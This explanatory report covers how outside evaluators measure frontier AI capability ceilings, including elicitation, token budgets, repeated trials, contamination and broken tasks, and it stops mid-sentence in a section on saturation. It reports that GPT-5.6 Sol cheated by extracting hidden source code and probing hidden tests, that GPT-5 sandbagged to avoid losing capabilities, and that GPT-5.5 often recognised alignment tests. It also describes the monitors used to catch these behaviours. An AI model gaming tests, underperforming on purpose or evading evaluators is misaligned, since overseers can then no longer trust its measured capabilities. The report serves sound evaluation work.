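# Outside evaluation of frontier AI capability ceilings, and review when developers dispute the results

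## What a capability ceiling is and who checks it

An AI model's capability ceiling is the most it can do in some domain, such as hacking or software research, under the best credible setup and a stated budget. Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of their day, make claims about these ceilings when they release a model. Many appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Developers may claim a benchmark record, or say that the model cannot yet do a certain dangerous thing and so may be released without stronger safeguards. Third-party evaluators, public or private bodies outside the developer, test some of these claims and sometimes get different results.

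One such claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, does not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company watches for. In this domain, it roughly means AI research that runs without people. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, examined the model and endorsed the claim (METR, 2026).

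But METR's own measurements gave that conclusion very little support. METR tries to find a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had run with the same basic software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counts it as success. Excluding those runs gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

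METR does not endorse any of these numbers. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not much more capable than others of its time. This inference is sensible and may well be right, but reasoning from the trend is least reliable when a model breaks the trend, and a safety threshold ought to catch such a model.

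### Four meanings of "ceiling"

People use the word "ceiling" for four different things, and METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol involves every one of them.

A capability ceiling, in the strict sense, applies to a single model under specific conditions. The same model may do more with better tools or more time, so a figure means little without those conditions.

A test also has an upper limit on what it can measure. Once the best models all score near 100 on a 100-question exam, the exam can no longer distinguish between them, which evaluators call saturation. METR's task suite has a less definite limit. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those take a skilled person eight hours or longer. Since May, METR's running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable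 with the current suite.

A plateau is a lasting slowdown or stop in the improvement of the best models, so showing one requires results from a series of models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for changes of pace in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted several candidate curves to past data on four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, the opposite of a plateau.

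A capability threshold, such as "Critical", is a level of dangerous capability, defined in a developer's safety framework, that calls for stronger safeguards. A developer certification is a developer's published statement that a model does or does not reach such a threshold, though few of these statements are certificates in any legal sense. Placing a model below a threshold does not establish how far below it the model is, or where the next model will land. Just over two months after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in a different domain, cybersecurity.

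An invented example shows what goes wrong when a reader runs two of these together. Suppose a developer releases three models in a row with true time horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours, and an evaluator tests all three on a suite that has hardly any tasks longer than 16 hours. Each model solves nearly everything. The three scores sit side by side near the maximum, and a reader who takes the top of the test for a plateau concludes that progress has stopped, when in fact it has doubled twice. (In METR's real data the symptom on GPT-5.6 Sol was an enormous error bar and not a flat line, but the cause is partly the same: too few long tasks to pin the number down.)

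### Why a failure proves less than a success

One genuine success proves that a model can do something, because the claim requires only one setup in which the model does it. The claim that a model cannot do something means that no credible setup would work, and evaluators can only try some of them. A failed run may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluator didn't give it a good enough chance to show it.

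Much of that chance lies in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, retries and instructions during a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. GPT-5.5 did better there when the harness used compaction, which preserves important context as a long run fills the model's working memory. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have found the model less capable.

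Budget matters as much. It limits the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money the model may use on a task. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised the budget on its own cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried. OpenAI rightly concludes from this that a score that is still rising with more budget describes performance under that harness and budget, so an evaluator should report it as a lower bound, not a ceiling.

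This work is generally called elicitation, which means drawing out a model's strongest performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and training. Even with good elicitation, a model may fail a task for reasons other than a lack of capability. Its safeguards may have made it refuse. The task may be broken, with a missing file or a wrong answer key. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming because it has detected that it is being tested.

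Chance also affects the results. METR runs each task six times, and a model with a true success rate of 39% on a task will fail all six runs about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). METR pools its results over more than a hundred tasks, so its overall estimate does not depend on any one of them. A claim about one particular dangerous task lacks that protection. A low success rate can also be dangerous when attempts are easy to repeat, as OpenAI points out. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in fifty independent tries.

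However, a success proves a capability only if it is genuine, as GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. OpenAI's playbook reports that METR's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found the runs in which the model exploited a shortcut and METR discounted them. A model may also have seen the answer in its training data. Evaluators therefore have to check successes as well as failures. A suspicious success is usually easier to investigate because there is a record of what the model did, whereas there is no record of how a failing model would have performed with a better harness that nobody built.

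The claim that a model cannot do X is more credible when the model fails at X in several strong harnesses, when extra budget stops helping, when its reasoning shows no sign of holding back, and above all when it fails at much easier tasks that X would require. Even a well-supported claim of this kind can still turn out to be wrong.

### How evaluators measure a time horizon

The time horizon comes up in many disputes about AI progress. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had time horizons of around 110 minutes.

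METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the length of each task. (For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.) It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. With $t$ for the human time, the curve has the form

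$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

where the data fix $a$ and $b$. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which this probability equals one half, which works out as $e^{a/b}$. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A time horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in that time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can handle two hours of an experienced employee's day. The 50% success rate is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results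 on the rest.

A time horizon is also not a capability ceiling, although people often treat it as one. By definition, a model completes some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. METR uses a small practice set of tasks to adjust its setup for each new model, but it keeps the task suite and scoring fixed so that models remain comparable. An evaluator trying to find the most one model could do would build the setup around that model.

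### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) was founded in 2022. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR is funded by donations and, by its own account, has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It has no government mandate. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The three done without company involvement all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

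Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge, and for sandbagging. It too works by agreement with developers, and says it ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and setting up a separate team to sell safety products (Apollo Research, 2026).

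Two of the evaluators are government bodies. The UK's AISI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, notably in cybersecurity, and tries to break their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and concentrates on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and notes that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps with the problem of refusals. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has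 stopped publishing its research.

Epoch AI and ARC Prize depend less on developers' goodwill. Epoch compiles benchmark results for many models and studies the trends in them. ARC Prize is a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. Its authority comes only from owning the benchmarks, and it verifies scores on tasks it keeps private.

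Outsiders lack the means for some kinds of elicitation. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them adversarially to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that work, so the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. The same post states that OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, and that some decline. METR takes no payment. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff, may narrow the gap in access between outsiders and developers.

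None of these bodies can compel a developer to submit to a test or to act on the result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but doesn't require it, according to NPR. Even government testers have limited power. In spring 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to verify that the final configuration held.

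## Drawing out the most a model can do

An evaluator has to decide what claim a test should support before running it, because a setup that suits one claim can undermine another. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim.

A capability ceiling is a claim that a model can complete a certain type of task under strong elicitation. To test such a claim, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. Showing that one system outperforms another requires a controlled comparison instead. Tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed, and both systems run in a shared harness or in a few harnesses chosen in advance, as with METR's time horizons. Testing a claim that a model's safeguards are robust requires a harness built to attack them. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding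 agent, to write a harness that kept a working bypass in place from one turn to the next. Simpler prompting might have missed how serious the weakness was.

OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models. Its advice to use strong elicitation is fairly credible, because doing so tends to raise scores on dangerous tasks, which can oblige the company to add safeguards. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own product, and warns that too large a budget can make a weakness in the safeguards look more likely or severe than it is. Both points are reasonable, but they also serve OpenAI's interests.

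Evaluators' own guidance mostly agrees with OpenAI's. Under the checklist in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix egregious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also have to prevent leakage between the tasks used to improve the setup and those used for the final measurement, and to report attempts that didn't work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. OpenAI wants the budget stated next to the score, but AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and want the score reported as a curve over a wide range of budgets.

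### Choosing the version of the model

A model's refusal to write an exploit is weak evidence about whether it could write one. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore gave both AISI and CAISI two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model: one representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals. CAISI's cyber experts worked mainly with the launch version and switched to the other when the launch version refused.

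Without such a version, refusals can spoil a test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined GPT-5.5 with the content filters off, but the model itself refused so often on one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. OpenAI partly addresses this problem in its own multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how by reporting a second score that counts every refusal as a success. The difference between the two scores is the most that refusals could have lowered the first.

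*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports testing low-refusal models and perhaps training them further on the capability of concern, because even people with few resources can often get around refusals with a jailbreak or basic fine-tuning. The report adds that the tested version should be the same as the released one or very close to it, since developers don't yet have reliable ways to confirm that later changes didn't alter a model's capabilities.

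### Building the harness and setting the budget

Compaction, the harness feature that improved GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's cyber ranges, can be simple. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, once the record of a task passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns and continued from there.

A model's token budget can determine whether it finishes a task at all. OpenAI says that increasing the budget tenfold improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail, and might have concluded that none of them could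 complete the attack.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter for safety. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. AISI has checked this only for hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot.

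AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating their cyber time horizons, so that it can compare models over time. Raising the limit to 50 million increases the best models' estimated 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 2-hour figure is useful for comparison but badly misleading as a ceiling. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

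Someone still has to decide when to stop paying. METR describes its own protocol for testing autonomous capabilities as a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost, which is about as much as any evaluator can promise. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, has proposed a more exact guide, the cost per successful solve. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt with budget $B$ costs $c(B)$ on average and succeeds with probability $p(B)$, the cost per success is

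$$\frac{c(B)}{p(B)}$$

When each attempt has a tiny token budget, hardly any succeed, so the number of tokens used per success is very high. That number falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already made a mistake they can't recover from. AISI suggests finding the budget that minimizes this number to avoid wasting tokens.

Choosing the run length with the lowest cost per success is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost, but a poor way to find a model's ceiling. Suppose short runs cost \$5 and succeed 20% of the time, while long runs cost \$12 and succeed 30% of the time. The short runs are cheaper per success, at \$25 against \$40, but the long runs show more of what the model can do. In AISI's experiment, around 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

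Cost per success can also reveal a change that a list of solved tasks understates. On Irregular's suite of 11 long hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved only two more than GPT-5.4 (7 versus 5), but the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, and OpenAI reports that the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* confirms that the cost fell but doesn't give the figure.

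### Repeating the attempt

Suppose a model fails a task in 30 independent attempts. If its true success rate per attempt is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a run of failures this long would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 30$ this gives about 9.5%. A model with that success rate has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so thirty straight failures are compatible with a model that would almost surely succeed for anyone who tried 50 times.

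Real evaluations often have fewer attempts than that. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios and failed one, which required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic. By the same formula, 0 successes in 16 trials put an upper bound of about 17% on its success rate in that scenario. Chance may also explain why GPT-5.4 failed a firewall scenario that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, though the two models may really differ there.

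More attempts lower the upper bound on a model's success rate, but slowly. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the bound down to 1%. At AISI's average cost of around \$10 per run with a 50-million-token limit, that would be \$3,000 for one task, which is affordable for a few critical tasks but expensive for a whole suite. To show that a specific attacker's chance of success is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make, so 300 failures cover only five attempts.

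Inferring a model's limits from repeated failures assumes that the attempts are independent and the setup is sound. If the harness has a bug that blocks the only route to success, 300 failures are no more informative than one. Evaluators can also learn from partial progress. On "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps without ever finishing, which indicates its ability much more precisely than a record of failed attempts would.

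Small samples also make successes hard to interpret. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of around 45%, a gap at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time.

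The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, because it also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's other range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did. The comparison on "The Last Ones" is only weak evidence. GPT-5.5's results on "The Last Ones" call for the same caution. OpenAI's system card reports 1 completion in 10 attempts, and AISI's later post reports 3 in 10. AISI doesn't explain the difference, which could be due to chance.

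### Deciding whether the curve has flattened

Once the runs are done, the evaluator plots the success rate against the number of tokens used and looks at the right-hand end. McFadyen and colleagues have a simple rule for this. Let $y(B)$ be the score, in percentage points, at the largest budget $B$. The remaining rate of improvement is

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

which is the gain per tenfold increase in budget, estimated from the last doubling. They treat the curve as having flattened when $g$ is below one point.

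By this rule, all ten models tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while the oldest and the newest had levelled off. The newest, the second Mythos Preview checkpoint, did so at a high score but short of the maximum.

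The evidence for calling that a measured ceiling is thin, because the study had only five runs per model on a single range. One extra step in one run would raise the average by 0.6 points and $g$ by about two, so a verdict of "flat" means that no run gained even one step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Runs that had already completed the range couldn't gain anything, so the verdict depends on the few that hadn't. The earlier checkpoint was still making progress at the same budget.

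A model's score can also stay flat as one resource increases but rise with another. HealthBench scores barely changed with more tokens, but letting models submit several answers raised them by about 14 points from the first submission to the best. Whether that gain should count depends on the user, because McFadyen and colleagues credited the best answer in each run. Models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and a patient without the marking scheme wouldn't know which answer to keep.

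On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. Few people asking a hard question have an answer key with which to give that feedback. But a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, so a credible test of hacking should include this kind of feedback.

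An evaluator should therefore report a ceiling only if the curve flattens in more than one strong harness, and otherwise report a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound but also relies on them to place the model below Critical in cybersecurity. A lower bound can't by itself rule out greater capability, so support for that placement has to come from how the model failed. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, the model found real bugs in hardened software but was poor at judging which ones to pursue and at turning them into working attacks.

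### Training the model on the task

Prompts and tools may not be enough to show the most a model can do when it refuses, holds back, or isn't used to the kind of task. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task, and then test it on similar tasks it hasn't seen. OpenAI did a version of this with gpt-oss before releasing the weights.

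*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out three conditions for training to draw out the most a model can do. A model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise that underperformance, and the penalty must remove it.

Each condition can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, one of which is secretly colluding with another AI. If the model holds back only on collusion, the training won't correct this and the test score will be too low. Making the training tasks more like the test tasks risks the opposite error, because the model may learn a skill it didn't have before. Training a model to imitate people may also teach it the wrong approach. Redwood notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research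 tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so a model trained to work like an expert might do worse than if left alone. Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because it rewards results whatever the method, but it has others.

Redwood offers an argument, not an experiment, and says that how well fine-tuning works is a messy empirical question. Still, a low score after serious fine-tuning is much better evidence that a model can't do something than a low score from prompting alone, at least when the training tasks are close to the dangerous task.

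### Margins for later, and the ceiling nobody can prove

Elicitation methods keep improving after a model's release, sometimes within months. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers either leave a margin, counting a model as safe only if it falls well short of the dangerous level, or give the assessment an expiry date and test again.

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the safety margin has to last until the next test, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model when someone finds a better way to draw out its capabilities. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so the margin has to cover any method invented later. Redwood doubts that any developer could build a test that stands in for the whole machine learning research community.

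This leads to the objection, correct if taken literally, that no finite amount of testing proves a ceiling, because somebody could always build a better harness or use another hundred million tokens.

But few release decisions need a claim that holds for every possible user with unlimited money. Redwood responds by comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skilled person for person. If this team can't get dangerous help from a model, a lone terrorist probably can't either. Both groups can use newly published methods, so the team can repeat the test as these appear. The forum likewise recommends matching the testing effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve.

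I think the reply works for weak attackers and gets worse as they get stronger.

A hostile state may have more specialists than any evaluator and may steal the weights, which removes the safeguards and the developer's chance to retest. Even for modest attackers, the evaluator has to spend far more than they do, judging by the ratio of 58 failures per attempt. AISI points out that more people can afford large token budgets as the price per token falls, so a claim about what \$1,000 can buy goes out of date sooner than a claim about 100 million tokens.

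A claim that respects these limits is narrow. For example, an evaluator might report that a model with reduced refusals, run with compaction and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, failed a given task 300 times, and that the last doubling of the token budget did not improve its results. The evaluator could then conclude that someone limited to five such attempts is unlikely to succeed before the next scheduled test.

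## Checking whether the score reflects the model or the test

Even a careful, well-funded test can give a score that misrepresents the model. Cheating and contamination raise scores, while refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging lower them. Evaluators have to look for both kinds of fault, because if they only search the failures for unfair tasks, they will find some, and correcting for them can only raise the score.

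### Cheating

Computer programs score most tasks for AI agents, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the work. METR counts this as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

To catch cheating, METR has another model read the runs and people check the ones it flags. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models, so it probably missed about one here, assuming the new model cheated in similar ways.

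METR marked the 14 runs as failures, which lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Those runs were about 4% of the total, but the correction cut the estimate by more than a quarter. This didn't matter much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR would have reached the same conclusion with either figure. It matters more for later models such as GPT-5.4, where the same correction cut the estimate by more than half.

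For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating. The 95% confidence interval around the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, so even its upper end is far below the 270 hours or more that METR gets by counting cheating as success. The reason for such a large gap is easier to see if METR's logistic curve is written in terms of odds. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$, then

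$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ measures how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Plotted against $\ln t$, the log-odds form a straight line that crosses zero at $t = h$. METR (2026) chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task that has many similar tasks in the suite.

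Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and on 45% of 16-hour tasks if cheating counts as failure. The line through those two points gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the second figure to 67%, the line becomes much flatter and the horizon rises to about 290 hours. These success rates are invented, and METR fits its curve to many tasks, but the mechanism is the same. A change of 22 percentage points on the 16-hour tasks multiplies the horizon by more than 20, and most of that increase lies beyond the longest task anyone has tested.

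Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no runs on several of the most informative long tasks. METR then had to fit the curve to shorter tasks and the few long ones that remained, which is why the 71-hour estimate is so uncertain.

Each way of counting cheating also assumes something about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting it as failure assumes that the model would have failed, so the score may be too low for a model that could have done the work but found an easier way. Counting it as success assumes that the model would have succeeded. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and they probably aren't if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard.

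A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating.

The time horizon alone can't support METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had judged that a horizon of 20 hours would still be too low for the catastrophic risks it was considering, though it hadn't said that anything above 20 hours would be dangerous. Only the lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 20 hours, and its confidence interval extends to 40 hours.

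The conclusion therefore depends on the long-term trend and the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Cheating on those benchmarks wouldn't undermine it, because cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging would undermine the conclusion, and so would saturation, because a much stronger model can get nearly the same score as its rivals when they all score close to the maximum.

### Contamination

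A model may have seen a task or its answer in training, or may find the answer online during the test. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

Evaluators can also compare scores on public and private tasks. About 15% of METR's suite is public. When METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

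Contamination would produce a gap like this, but there is another plausible explanation. Almost all of the gap came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are public. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had never succeeded on one of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also notes that RE-Bench is mostly about optimisation, and that Opus 4.6 did very well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests. METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

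This is probably right, although an outsider can't check Anthropic's answer without seeing the training data. METR published both figures, which is reasonable when it can neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion.

### Refusals and broken tasks

Refusals are usually visible in the transcript, so evaluators can count them and report how many samples were invalidated. Evaluators can also test a version of the model that refuses less, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

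Broken tasks take more work to find. A task may require a tool that the agent doesn't have, or its scoring program may accept only one of several correct solutions. Evaluators usually check for these problems by reading the failed runs. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it covers only failed runs. Removing the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

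Broken tasks can also make progress appear to stop. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 coding problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

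OpenAI deliberately picked problems that models found difficult, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 of the 138 problems audited, or 16% of the full set. If the tests on those problems rejected every correct solution that didn't match some unstated requirement, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. In practice a model could score higher, because a correct solution may meet the requirement by chance or because the model was trained on the original solution. OpenAI's audit found that models had been trained on some of the problems, so a score well above 84% could be a sign of contamination.

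Epoch AI had a similar issue with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026, it published a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. A low score on the original version could therefore reflect the benchmark's mistakes as well as the model's, and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

A much smaller fault rate can matter when the claim is about reliability. To measure a 99% time horizon, METR (2026) says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If broken tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

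### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is the hardest of these faults to detect, because deliberate failure can look exactly like ordinary failure. Apollo Research tests for it by giving a model a reason to do badly on questions it can answer. In its test of GPT-5.5, the context implied that high scores might lead to the removal of the model's knowledge or block its release.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions, and 99.6% on a third where it had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo Research's tests of this kind. The tests can catch sandbagging, since *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 did underperform to avoid losing capabilities.

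But the incentive meant to tempt GPT-5.5 often seemed to reveal that it was being tested. On the third set of questions, 52% of the samples with the incentive contained moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, compared with 0% of the samples without it. Some of them explicitly called it a sandbagging or deception test.

A model that recognises a test for sandbagging has a reason to answer honestly, but it might also recognise a test for dangerous capabilities and have a reason to fail it.

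The low error rate eases this concern slightly. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong, so even if all of those came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, accuracy in that group would still be about 99.2%. The model therefore also answered correctly when it didn't write that it was being tested. However, it may have noticed without writing so, and evaluators have no reliable way to tell.

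Apollo's result is good evidence that this version of GPT-5.5 doesn't readily underperform on this type of question when it has an obvious motive to. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would hold back during a long hacking task, or for a reason nobody had suggested to it.

METR also looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by examining the visible reasoning in 81 transcripts, using automated monitoring and human review. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. It had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, but real sandbagging might be less obvious. METR acknowledges that it might not have found direct evidence even if sandbagging was happening. The method also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR didn't verify that assurance.

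Evaluators can't fix sandbagging by rescoring the runs, since they don't know which failures were deliberate. They can try to train it away, within the limits described by Redwood Research, or check whether the score fits other evidence. METR compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected given the computing power used in training. To pass that check, a sandbagging model would have to hold back by a similar amount on the other benchmarks too.

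GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI noticed and shared the incidents, because this suggests OpenAI would notice more worrying behaviour too. METR would be more concerned about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that evaluators can't determine whether a model has learned this with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

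### Saturation

Even if nobody cheats and every task works, a test can be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Suppose one model scores 94% on a 200-question test and another scores 96%. They differ by four questions. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

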